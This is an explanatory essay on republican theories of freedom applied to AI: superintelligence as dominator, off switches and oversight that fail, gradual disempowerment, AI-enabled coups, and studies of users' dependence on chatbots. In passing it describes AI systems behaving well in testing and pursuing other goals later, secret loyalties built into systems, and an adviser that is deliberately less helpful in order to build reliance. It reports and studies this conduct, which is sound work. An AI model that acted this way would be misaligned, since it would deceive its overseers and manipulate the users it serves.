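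The comparison with pets is slightly misleading. Owners interfere with their pets all the time, deciding when they eat, whether they go out and whether they breed. A superintelligence that left people alone would be more like the kindly slave owner. On the other hand, many countries have laws that protect pets from cruel owners, whereas nobody could protect people from the superintelligence. Neither difference weakens the argument, because it depends on the system's power and not on how much people's lives would resemble a pet's.

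Sparrow concludes that if AI research might lead to a superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to do it at all. He doesn't deny that people might sometimes have good reason to agree to become an AI's pets. But the benefits would have to be spectacular, and people should recognise that they would be giving up their freedom in exchange.

### The same argument about God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, explains why it matters whether Sparrow is right. If life under a friendly superintelligence is the best possible outcome and is still bad, we can decide against building one without working out the odds. Most people will board a plane although it might crash, because they expect it to arrive safely, but nobody would board if the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived. Not everybody thinks life under a friendly superintelligence would be bad. Steve Wozniak,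 a co-founder of Apple, has said that people would want to be the family pet.

Luck restates Sparrow's argument in terms of what we should want:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

He then replaces "a friendly superintelligence" with "God". He means the God described by the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who is all-powerful, all-knowing and free from irrational influences, and therefore always does what is best. The parallel requires only that God have at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the superintelligence. It holds even if God has never intervened in the world, as long as God could. If Sparrow's argument is sound, it seems we should not want this God to exist either. Anyone who wants God to exist, whether or not they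 believe that God does, must find a relevant difference between the two cases or reject one of the argument's premises.

Luck finds that Sparrow's reasons for thinking a friendly superintelligence would dominate us apply equally to a perfectly good God. Such a God would interfere only for the best, but people would have no more control over God than over a benevolent dictator. God might ask their opinion before flooding the world, but they couldn't overthrow God if they disagreed. They also couldn't look God in the eye as an equal, so the relationship would fail Pettit's eyeball test.

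That leaves agency as a possible difference. Sparrow suspects that a system designed to be incapable of wanting certain things might not be an agent, and so not "genuinely" intelligent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. Sparrow may be thinking of a system that is incapable of far more desires than that. But a perfectly good and rational God would also be incapable of a great many desires, including all immoral or irrational ones, and theists don't usually conclude that God isn't an agent.

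Some people can accept the conclusion about God. In *The Last Word* (1997), the philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that he hoped there was no God, which he called a "cosmic authority problem". For a republican who feels the same way, Luck's parallel is no objection to Sparrow. It has force only for people who are more confident that God's existence would be good than that the republican premises are true.

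Even a believer can accept the weaker conclusion that domination is one reason against wanting something to exist, and that other reasons may outweigh it. She can then say that God's existence takes some freedom from people but is well worth it. Sparrow similarly allows that spectacular benefits might justify becoming an AI's pets. He and the believer would then disagree only about how much freedom is worth, which the comparison with God can't settle.

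Luck passes over two differences between God and a superintelligence that matter when deciding whether to build one. Swinburne's God can't fail to be good, but engineers would have to make a superintelligence friendly, and they might fail without knowing it. Nobody decides whether God exists, whereas the people who built a superintelligence would be putting everyone else under its power, probably without asking them. Because of these differences, someone can consistently hope that God exists and object to building a superintelligence, though neither difference shows that God wouldn't dominate us.

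### Should we want to be completely free?

Luck himself suggests rejecting the claim that we should want to be free, at least without qualification. He imagines two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps people develop technologies that transform them. In both, they become decadent and decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their life of luxury. In the first future, the superintelligence can't act against humanity's interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, although the superintelligence dominates humanity in it. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", which means as free as we can be while leaving room for a dominator that would interfere only when it was right to do so.

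A republican can agree that stopping the attack is better, since otherwise humanity will dominate any aliens it doesn't destroy. But the example doesn't show that the power to stop it has to be unchecked. Police officers can stop an assault without dominating the attacker if the law controls what they do. Similarly, the superintelligence could be required to get permission from a court of humans and aliens before acting against humanity's wishes, which would save the aliens without leaving everyone at its mercy. Luck could reply that no court could enforce its rulings against a superintelligence. That is probably true, but it means that people would have to accept domination because they had no better option, which is still a reason for regret.

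Luck's other example is parenthood. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents could raise children without dominating them only by sacrificing more important things, such as intimacy. She thinks parents should choose the least dominating arrangement they can. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, and he acknowledges that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Another difference is that a parent's power normally ends as children grow up, while the gap between people and a superintelligence might be permanent.

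Philosophers of religion disagree about whether God has authority over people because God is their parent. Nicholas Hadsell holds that view, but Swan (2026), in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?*, thinks parenthood is the wrong model for mature rational creatures and that in Scripture God deals with them mainly through covenants. A superintelligence might likewise make a binding agreement with humanity. But if it could break the agreement whenever it liked, people would be relying on its honesty instead of its kindness.

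### Do built-in motives count as a check?

Engineers might hope to improve on a kind or honest system by training one to want only what people want. That would make people free only if such training counts as a check on the system's power.

Republicans normally deny that the powerful can reduce domination by restraining themselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Pettit applies this even to people who believe that interfering would be wrong, because they might still do it out of weakness or malice (2012, quoted in Simpson). Training a system to have good motives doesn't remove the domination, just as a slave owner whose parents raised him to be kind still has a master's power.

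But Pettit makes an exception for an inner obstacle that disables someone the way a phobia does. A jailer who is terrified of heights can't follow a prisoner onto the roof even if he decides to, whereas one who stays below because he thinks the prisoner deserves to escape can follow as soon as he changes his mind.

Simpson describes a test for this kind of case, which Kolodny attributes to republicans but does not endorse. We suppose that someone decides to interfere, keep everything else as fixed as possible, and ask whether he succeeds. The frightened jailer fails, but the principled jailer succeeds, because once we suppose that he has decided to chase the prisoner, his principles no longer hold him back.

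Training could limit either what a system can do or what it tries to do. If engineers removed everything a system knew about breaking into computers, it would fail at a break-in even if it tried, at least until it learned how again. If they instead taught it to respect people's privacy, it could still break in if it stopped caring about privacy. Training a system to want only what people want is more like teaching it to respect privacy, since it affects only what the system tries to do. So on the usual republican view, such training is not a check on the system's power.

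The test is difficult to apply to a system that could never stop being benevolent, because applying it means supposing that the system decides to interfere, which it can't do. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican ideas about freedom "to their limits". A guarantee that the system *would* never turn on people is not enough for him, because it could if it wanted to. He thinks people would be free only if it *could not*, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. He therefore seems to accept that unalterable built-in motives could protect people's freedom. Pettit's exception supports this conclusion, since he also accepts checks that put interference "cognitively off the menu".

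This exception would probably cover few real systems. A phobia restrains someone because he can't get rid of it by deciding to. For a superintelligence's motives to restrain it in the same way, it must be unable to change them by reflecting on them, retraining itself, or building a successor without them. The more capable the system, the harder that would be to guarantee, and Sparrow doubts that we could do it. Even success would be dangerous, because if the engineers misunderstood people's interests, the system would keep acting on their mistake. People also might not know whether they had succeeded, since a system can behave well during testing and pursue other goals later.

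If a hardwired system isn't an agent, as Sparrow suggests it might not be, then on Pettit's account it couldn't dominate anybody, since only agents dominate. The power would belong to whoever could change its design. But Pettit counts something as an agent if it reliably pursues goals in changing circumstances, and a system with unalterable motives could do that well. So Luck is probably right that such a system could be an agent, and republicans still have to ask whether its motives really prevent it from dominating people.

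Good motives may matter even if they are not a check on power. Melvin Rogers, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, argues that Black American republicans of the nineteenth century wanted white Americans' attitudes to change as well as the law, because legal checks alone would not make white Americans value them as equals. People living with a superintelligence might also care how it regarded them, not only whether anyone could restrain it.

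### Would not, could not, or could be stopped

If a superintelligence leaves people alone, their lives may go equally well whether it would not interfere, could not interfere, or would meet resistance if it tried. On the republican view, whether those people are dominated depends on which of these is true.

| | It would not interfere | It could not interfere | People could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
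| What restrains it? | Its own motives | A lack of means or skill, or a truly disabling design | People's power to overrule it or switch it off |
| What if it decided to interfere? | It would succeed | It would fail | People would stop it |
| Who could remove the restraint? | The system itself | Whoever could redesign it | Whoever controls the switch |
| Does it dominate people? | Yes | No, in the choices the limit covers | No, if they could stop it in time |

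Limits and switches give power to the people who control them, as with the company's weekend agent. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues similarly that if a system's alignment (making its goals fit human ones) coerces its users, the main coercer is whoever chose its constraints, and the system is only the means. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers a system that pursues human goals and is strong enough to dominate humanity. The people it served could take control of everyone else, and the paper concludes that plausibly no human can be trusted with so much power. A republican would add that even a trustworthy person with that power would dominate others, as a kind machine would.

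Training a system to want what people want has the same problem, because people want different things. Someone has to decide whose wishes count and what the system should do when they conflict. Unless everyone shares control of that decision, whoever makes it has power over the rest.

An off switch is a check on an AI system only if people can use it in practice. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a superintelligence that does a limited job, such as checking whether states comply with treaties. It tries to do the job properly, and human institutions have the legal power to suspend or dissolve it. Rost thinks it would still dominate people, because they couldn't effectively use that power against something so much more capable. A legislature can control a central bank because it can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace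 them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. With a superintelligence they would all fail together, because each requires overseers who can judge for themselves how well the system is doing its job.

Using the switch might also do people too much harm. Suppose they depend on the superintelligence for medicine and electricity, and would lose 90 of their 100 units of welfare by switching it off. They would then put up with any interference that took less than 90 units from them, just as the bank customer would give in to any threat that was less bad for her than moving her account. Rost describes several ways in which a system's role could grow and so make people more dependent on it. Legislatures might hand the system one task after another because it did each one better. In an emergency, it might exceed its powers and win approval afterwards. The boundaries of its job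 might also be vague, since most problems of government are connected.

Rost suggests that a superintelligence might choose to accept correction because it saw that keeping people's trust helped it govern well. Rost compares it to Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC to deal with a military crisis. He could have held power for six months but resigned after sixteen days. However, Roman dictators lived among people who expected them to resign and could punish them if they didn't. A superintelligence that nobody could punish would accept correction only because it chose to, so it would still belong in the "would not" column.

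Rost concludes that republicans need a new theory of what it means to control a ruler far more capable than the people it rules. This may overstate the problem, because Pettit's theory already clearly implies that such a ruler dominates people. The theory lacks a remedy, apart from Sparrow's proposal not to build such a system.

Pettit once wrote more hopefully about machines. After explaining in his 1997 book how a republic should limit both private domination and domination by the state, he worried that his proposals were an unattainable wish-list. Perhaps, he wrote, only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain such a regime. Luck thinks this may show that Pettit's intuitions run counter to Sparrow's, though he allows that it may be only a rhetorical device. Even taken literally, the remark is about machines sustaining republican institutions rather than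 ruling without them. Incorruptible machines might make excellent judges or auditors, but they would still have to answer to citizens, because those institutions exist so that nobody has to depend on a ruler's good character.

Several superintelligences with different aims might check one another, as Rost also suggests. People would be safe from any one system as long as the others were willing to protect them, much as Simpson's slave is safe from his eager master while the other two refuse to help. Lovett and Pettit's jogger is safe from most pairs of neighbours because finding out whether they would act together is slow and risky, but superintelligent systems might find this out about one another in a second.

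## Loss of human influence with no one in charge

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which people lose their influence although no AI system, company or government sets out to take it. Several superintelligent systems would have to agree with one another before they could take power together, but the AI systems in this future needn't conspire or disobey anyone. They only have to do most jobs better or more cheaply than people.

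### Why societies have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because all three depend on human work. They think this dependence probably matters more, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

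A shopper in a rich country can count on finding coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn their living by getting it to her. She can afford it because somebody pays her for her work. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most of the economy therefore consists of people producing things for other people.

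Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that wants a skilled workforce has a reason to build schools, and even a totalitarian one needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Rulers of states that live on oil revenue need less from ordinary citizens and tend to answer to them less, which suggests what happens when a government's dependence on its people weakens.

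Customs and ideas also spread only if people take them up. A custom that ruins a community usually dies out with it, which has limited the damage harmful ideas do, though it has never stopped them from spreading. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what circulated, an idea could spread widely even while the people exposed to it did badly. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, concedes this point about culture.

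AI could end the dependence in all three cases. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. If AI systems can do nearly every kind of mental work, people will have far fewer other tasks to move to. A firm that has a human check every decision will lose business to rivals that don't. Strikers have little leverage over an employer who can replace them with software, and a government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are productive. Each person who makes these changes may be acting sensibly, as when a minister automates an office to shorten long queues.

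A government could try to protect people by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues think that using one system to repair another can move the problem like this. Companies could also spend profits on lobbying against these measures.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People who are relatively disempowered may be richer than they are now, but they direct a shrinking share of what society does. The paper compares them to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the states around them. People who are absolutely disempowered struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. If harm means having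 less welfare than before, only absolute disempowerment would count as harm, unless influence is part of welfare.

### Could people keep their influence?

People who lose their jobs might still own land, shares and businesses. They could vote out directors who ignored their interests and pay AI advisers to warn them of trouble. But people can lose real power while keeping it formally. Much of British government is still done in the King's name, though he decides hardly any of it. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution even though they started from a strong position.

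In any case, ownership gives more protection to people who own a lot than to people who live on their wages. If the owners do keep control, the result is rule by a few rather than the disempowerment of humanity. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter considers the argument for such a concentration of power more robust than the argument for humanity's disempowerment.

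Another proposal is to give everyone a personal AI system that faithfully represents them. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that this would help a little, but points out that states and corporations pursue goals of their own and would have AI too. In its illustrative example, individuals start with 60% of the influence in the world, and states and corporations with 20% each. If AI doubled what individuals could do but quadrupled what states and corporations could do, individuals' share would fall to 43%, even if everyone's assistant were perfectly loyal.

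Corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction from humans, would keep open the possibility of changing course. Some people, including a commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, think gradual disempowerment is the sort of problem it would solve. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does what its owner wants. A director who can correct her company's AI may still leave it alone, because correcting it would mean hiring people again and losing customers to a cheaper competitor.

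Delegating work to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of restoring it. People who delegate decisions may keep the right to take them back, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why people might lose these means of regaining control, but do not estimate how likely this is. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, adds that people might also lose the skills they would need to regain control. In his scenario, the AI acts in people's best interests throughout, and humanity ends up like an adult under the care of a guardian.

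Some users already report the kind of pressure the argument relies on. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults understand dependence on AI, one participant felt that people are under pressure to move faster, so that "spending hours unaided on a problem has a low return on investment". Participants also described losing ability and confidence, though these are self-assessments rather than measurements of what they can do.

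### A coup has a dominator

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) start from a similar observation about human labour but warn of a different danger. Even dictators now need soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out their orders. With advanced AI, a small group or even one person might be able to seize power without either. According to a summary of the report, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

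Davidson and his co-authors identify three things that would make a coup easier. Institutions might replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to the person at the top. Someone might build a secret loyalty into systems that other people use. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

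Republican theorists can easily identify the dominator in a coup. They would also say that the domination starts before the coup. If a president commands an automated army that will obey any order he gives, he dominates the citizens even if he plans to step down after losing the next election.

Part of gradual disempowerment is ordinary domination too. On Pettit's view, citizens control a democratic state partly because they can resist it in the last resort. A state that no longer needs their taxes, labour or military service can ignore their resistance. Such a state has *imperium*, even if it never planned to free itself from its citizens and its ministers are mild and conscientious. The economy remains hard to classify, because people may lose influence there without any organisation gaining unchecked power over them.

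### Can a market dominate?

In a hypothetical economy of many thousands of firms, nearly all run by AI systems, a former lorry driver can't find paid work, and her rent has doubled because firms want the land for data centres. Nobody planned this or can change it alone. No firm is big enough to set prices, and one that hired her out of kindness would soon go bankrupt.

The labour republicans complained that a wage worker could leave any one employer but had to find another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this can't be a complaint against a particular employer, because a worker who hasn't yet taken a job is not subject to one. If he still can't afford to refuse every employer, the reason must be who owns the land and the tools. Alex Gourevitch calls this structural domination.

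The lorry driver has a different problem, because no employer wants her. A version of the labour republicans' argument still applies to her. She needs a patron instead of a boss, such as the state, a charity or a relative who owns shares, and she can't refuse all of them either.

In a 2018 reading of Marx, William Clare Roberts finds a more general argument that doesn't depend on anyone looking for a job. Someone who belongs to a master has to consult the master's will before doing anything. Producers in a market have to consult profitability in much the same way, because if they make what they think best instead of what pays, they will lose their business to competitors who make what pays. Producers also can't challenge the market except by selling something better or cheaper, which keeps the market going.

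This account fits the AI economy more closely than the other structural accounts do. The market pressure that keeps the driver out of work also stops every firm from hiring her, whether humans or machines run the firms. But the account also implies that the market dominates a billionaire who must chase profits, just as it dominates the driver. Something else would have to explain why her complaint is so much more serious than his.

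Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan explain the difference by status. They think laws, norms and customs dominate people by giving them unequal standing. Gädeke accepts that individuals can dominate too if such a system backs them, but Hasan denies that individuals as such ever do. On their view, the AI economy would dominate the driver if it came with rules or habits that made her voice count for less, for instance if officials stopped answering letters from people who didn't pay tax. It is less clear that it would dominate her if everyone kept the same rights and got the same polite hearing but had less influence each year.

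Pettit and Lovett reply that structures help agents to dominate but don't themselves dominate, a position that Hasan calls the facilitation view. Václav Havel described a greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia who put the regime's slogans in his shop window. A structural theorist can say that the system dominated people through the greengrocer, whereas on the facilitation view the regime dominated people through the system, which included the greengrocer's slogans. Hasan objects that this view leaves no essential difference between a slave owner, who relies on law and custom, and a bandit, who relies on a gun. Pettit can accept this, since he thinks a mugger dominates his victim.

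The AI economy is harder for the facilitation view because there may be no agent behind the system. Pettit would first look for one. The AI systems running the firms might be agents, but competition leaves each of them little choice about how to treat the driver, so none has much power to interfere with her at will. The state is a better candidate, because it would dominate her if it could grant or cut off her income as it pleased.

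But suppose the state then loses this power, because companies can move their profits abroad or because officials no longer understand the systems that collect its taxes. She now has no income, and nobody can grant or refuse her one. On Pettit's account she is less dominated than before, although her situation is much worse. He can still call her loss a grave misfortune that a republic ought to have prevented, but he can't say that the loss itself is domination. Anyone who defends the ambitious claim that domination is the test of serious harm therefore needs one of the structural accounts, and has to give up the idea that we can always ask who holds the power.

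### Three kinds of disempowerment

"Disempowerment" covers several conditions, and Bales separates three of them in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who decides how the team trains has power over the players, but with their consent and for their benefit, so Bales doesn't think they are disempowered. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a good life, including to get food and shelter and to make friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops.

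Bales is writing about AI systems that seize power, but his terms also distinguish a coup from gradual disempowerment. A general who takes over the world with an automated army dominates everybody else but does not disenfranchise humanity, because Bales counts even the whims of a single human dictator as human influence. Relative disempowerment could disenfranchise humanity without anyone dominating it. People might live comfortably, with no identifiable master, while having less and less influence over the future of civilisation. The lorry driver is also incapacitated.

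People can also lose power that nobody else gains. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. If AI-run supply chains became so tangled that no person or system could reliably get food to a town, the town would lose control over its food supply and no one would gain it. Republican theorists look for a shift of power from one party to another, which does not happen in this case.

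### Measuring one person's loss

If people can lose power without anyone dominating them, it would help to measure the loss directly. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, does this for a person who takes advice from an AI system. Leaving out some technical conditions, the definition is

*loss of power = what the person could have attained at the start, without the adviser − what the person can expect to attain as things now stand*

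Both amounts are measured by what the person wanted at the start. A negative result means the adviser has left the person better placed.

Suppose a retired man values an evening with friends at 1 unit and an evening at home at 0. Left to himself, he would see his friends on each of the next ten evenings, for a total of 10 units. But he has fallen into the habit of asking a chatbot what to do, and half the time he does whatever it suggests. If it always suggests staying in, he will see his friends five times on average, so his expected loss is 10 − 5 = 5 units.

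Oberman shows that the loss always splits into three parts:

*loss = cost of past steering + lost guarantee − credit for good advice*

The harm from past steering is whatever would remain if the man stopped listening to the chatbot today. His friends may have tired of his excuses and now invite him on only eight evenings out of ten. The lost guarantee is the difference between how well he could do from now on without the chatbot and how well he can be sure of doing with it, however bad its advice. The credit is how much better he does than that guaranteed minimum because the chatbot's actual advice isn't the worst possible.

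| Invitations in ten evenings | The chatbot's advice | Cost of past steering | Lost guarantee | Credit for good advice | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Always stay in | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | Always go out | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | Always stay in | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | Always go out | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In the second row the total is zero, because the chatbot tells the man to do what he would have done anyway. But he is now guaranteed only five evenings, because that is all he would get if its advice changed. The total therefore leaves out power that someone holds but doesn't use, just as an ordinary welfare calculation leaves out the kindly master's power. The lost guarantee reflects that power, and Oberman presents the guarantee as a quantitative version of Pettit's idea of freedom.

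But a lost guarantee isn't proof of domination either. The guarantee depends on the worst advice the chatbot could give, whether or not anyone could make it give that advice. Suppose the man's chatbot is an old program that runs on his own computer by fixed rules. Its maker is dead, nobody else can alter it, and for no good reason it always suggests staying in. He loses 5 units, all in the guarantee column, but nobody dominates him. If a company ran the program and could rewrite its suggestions, the company would have power over him but the figures would be the same, so we still have to ask who can interfere.

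People who never asked for an AI's advice can lose influence too. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an AI assistant helping one person while a bystander shared the same space. When the assistant could intervene directly, the bystander lost power in 96% of the generated settings if the assistant worked out its user's goal and pursued it, and in 27% if it tried to maximise its user's power. The bystander's loss was a side effect of helping the user. These are simple artificial worlds, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in an office or a town.

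Oberman's model also shows how dependence can grow without anyone wanting it to. In the model, each message that encourages reliance turns a fixed share of the person's remaining independence into reliance. If the share is 10%, reliance rises from zero to 10% after one such message and to 19% after two. People who rely on an adviser also tend to approve of its answers, so an adviser rewarded for approval may do best by being slightly less helpful now to build reliance for later. Whether this works depends on how long the relationship lasts. In one worked example, the best strategy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen.

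Checking a system once, before its release, therefore can't show how much influence it will eventually have. A limit on influence that the conversation can't loosen would restrict how much of the guarantee people lose, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough would remove its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure would bring back the man's lost invitations. The model is mathematical, not a study of real users, and it leaves out two changes that matter a good deal to gradual disempowerment, the fading of unused skills and the adviser's reshaping of what people want.

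### What happens in real conversations

The largest study of real users is *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at Anthropic. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations. Another rated the rest and summarised its findings in groups, and no researcher read the conversations themselves.

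Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so the study mainly rated each conversation's potential for these harms. For example, a conversation had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs if the chatbot confirmed a delusion about a government plot. The study also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user returning to say she regretted sending a message the chatbot had written.

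| | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgments left to the chatbot | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions left to the chatbot | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but chatbots have many users. If a service had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. In some of the worst cases, the chatbot wrote a user's romantic messages word for word over 50 or more exchanges, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before replying.

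The figures could be too high or too low. Sharma and colleagues think they probably undercounted the harm that occurred, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it so. But the chatbot endorsed users' existing beliefs more often than it invented new ones, and some of those users would have kept those beliefs anyway. The model's ratings came within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale. The study also covers only one week of conversations with one company's chatbot, and most of them were with a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

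Sharma and colleagues say that their definition concerns outcomes rather than capacities, so their study doesn't measure how many users anyone dominates. If Anthropic could quietly change what Claude tells people about their marriages, it would have that power even over users whose conversations went well, but those users wouldn't appear in the table. Conversely, a user who sends a message he later regrets has suffered a real loss even if nobody had any power over him.

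A small number of users treated the chatbot as a master. They called it "Master" or "owner", asked its permission for ordinary decisions, and told it that it knew better than they did. Lovett holds that consent doesn't rule out domination, so their choosing this doesn't settle whether they are dominated. Whether they could stop matters more. Someone who enjoys it as a game can easily close the window, but someone who says she can't get through the day without the chatbot would find it hard to leave, and whoever controls its answers has some power over her.

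In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of approving ratings than average. Such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the people who leave ratings may have changed over that time. Companies have long trained their chatbots on human preferences, and a company that trained on ratings like these could make its users more dependent each year without anyone there deciding to.

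## Serious harms without domination, and the complaint of inferiority

If Anthropic finds that its users are becoming too dependent on Claude, it can at least train the model differently. But AI systems could do much worse harm that nobody chose or had the power to inflict at will.

Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic system that a public regulator has approved. Doctors can overrule the system, and patients can sue if it is wrong. It mistakes a woman's torn artery for indigestion, the doctor on duty agrees, and she dies. A larger accident might involve a power grid. An elected board controls the software that balances supply and demand, and outside engineers test it every month. During a cold snap, the software mishandles a combination of faults that nobody had thought to test, and 400 people freeze to death. In the worst case, all the world's governments jointly run a laboratory where AI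 systems design vaccines. Every country sends inspectors, but the systems design a virus by mistake, and it escapes and kills everyone.

On Pettit's definition, nobody dominated these victims. Interference must be done knowingly, and nobody knew what was about to happen. And nobody could have killed these people at will, because the regulator, the board or the inspectors would have stopped them. A welfare theorist can easily explain why the accidents are so grave, since the victims lost years of life.

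A republican can reply that many accidents happen because someone is free to be careless. In his 2026 paper, Pettit includes the power to act with "negligent indifference" to other people's interests among the inequalities of power that the law should reduce. A company that can skip safety tests whenever it likes has this kind of power over everyone who depends on its software. But careful people under strict supervision also make mistakes, and those mistakes can be just as deadly.

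Pettit also has an account of losses that nobody intended, such as being born with little capacity to earn a living or having hard-earned skills made redundant by a new technology. He thinks the state should give people in these positions the resources to exercise their basic liberties, partly so that others can't use their plight to push them into contracts that would leave them dominated. They have a complaint against the state because it could put things right, even if no offender caused the problem. This explains well the complaint of people who lost their homes or livelihoods in the blackout, but it doesn't explain what was so bad for the people who died, since nobody can exploit them now.

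A republican may say that death is so grave because it ends all of a person's basic liberties. But that explanation depends on the loss of the choices, not on anyone's power over them. A fatal infection takes away the same choices, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, disease dominates people only in a metaphorical sense. So any of the three accidents refutes the ambitious claim that AI does serious harm only when it subjects people to unchecked power.

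A defender could make the weaker claim that domination is the only serious *political* evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this claim in which minimising domination is the best way to deal with every other political evil. That is sometimes true of accidents, because inspectors who limit a company's power may also find faults in its software. But citizens who fully control their own electricity grid can still vote for a cheap and unreliable one, and some of them would freeze during outages even though they dominated nobody.

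Extinction is a particularly awkward case for non-domination because it leaves nobody unfree. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt ask whether values such as freedom and justice conflict with concern for the far future, and find that some political values might even support that concern. Non-domination gives little support to concern about extinction.

### If Columbus had never landed

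Accidents can do serious harm without anyone having power over the victims. Someone can also have power over others and do no further harm with it, which raises the question of how bad the power itself is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the philosopher Corey Katz, describes a hypothetical case in which Columbus sails around the edges of the Americas without landing and never uses his power to exploit and destroy the societies there. If a capacity to interfere is enough for domination, and Columbus knew he had it, then he dominated the people on the shore, though it seems strange to call this a story of European domination.

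Katz (2017), in *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity*, distinguishes a relational conception of domination from an outcome conception. On a relational conception like Pettit's, domination depends on who has power over whom, while on the outcome conception it consists of unjust harm to people who can't resist. Katz was writing about climate change, through which people living now may harm people born after they are dead. The two groups never share a society, so it is hard to describe the harm in terms of a relationship. He argues that either conception can apply to future generations, but only if we make different choices about definitions and values than Pettit and Lovett did.

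The outcome conception explains why the voyage without a landing seems harmless, but it also implies that the kindly master doesn't dominate his slaves, which republicans can't accept. It seems better to say that unused power can dominate people and that using it is usually much worse.

A republican can explain part of the difference, because conquest and slavery put more people under more power for longer. But suppose two companies can each switch off the insulin pumps they have sold, and no one constrains either of them. One never uses this power, while the other uses it once and kills a thousand people. Both companies keep the same power afterwards, so their surviving customers are equally dominated. Someone who could act against only one company would choose the one that killed people, and not just because it may kill again. The thousand deaths are grounds for a separate complaint, which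 a comparison of the companies' powers leaves out.

### Being set beneath another person

Niko Kolodny thinks that the republican definition makes domination inescapable, and that the real complaint is about being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. In *The Pecking Order*, a short introduction to his book of the same name, Kolodny (2024) argues that many familiar political ideas presuppose this complaint and cannot be explained by fair shares of goods and protection of natural rights alone.

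*What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (Sharp, 2023) reviews Kolodny's book and sets out its argument. Kolodny begins with two kinds of claim that most political philosophers accept. People can ask others to improve their situation when this isn't too burdensome, and they have rights against others invading their bodies and perhaps their property. He argues that these claims can't fully explain why discrimination and corruption are wrong, or why a state that treats everyone well still has to justify its rule. He therefore adds a third claim, against being made another person's inferior.

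Accidents are less of a problem for him than for a defender of the ambitious claim, because inferiority is only one of the complaints he recognizes. He can say that the hospital patient had a claim to a better diagnosis, if providing one wasn't too burdensome, even though nobody treated her as an inferior.

On Pettit's summary, Kolodny recognises three kinds of subordination:

- being under another person's dominating power, as a worker may be under an employer's;
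- having less power than another person in other matters, for instance when one resident can get the council to act and his neighbour can't;
- getting less respect, courtesy or help than others for no good reason.

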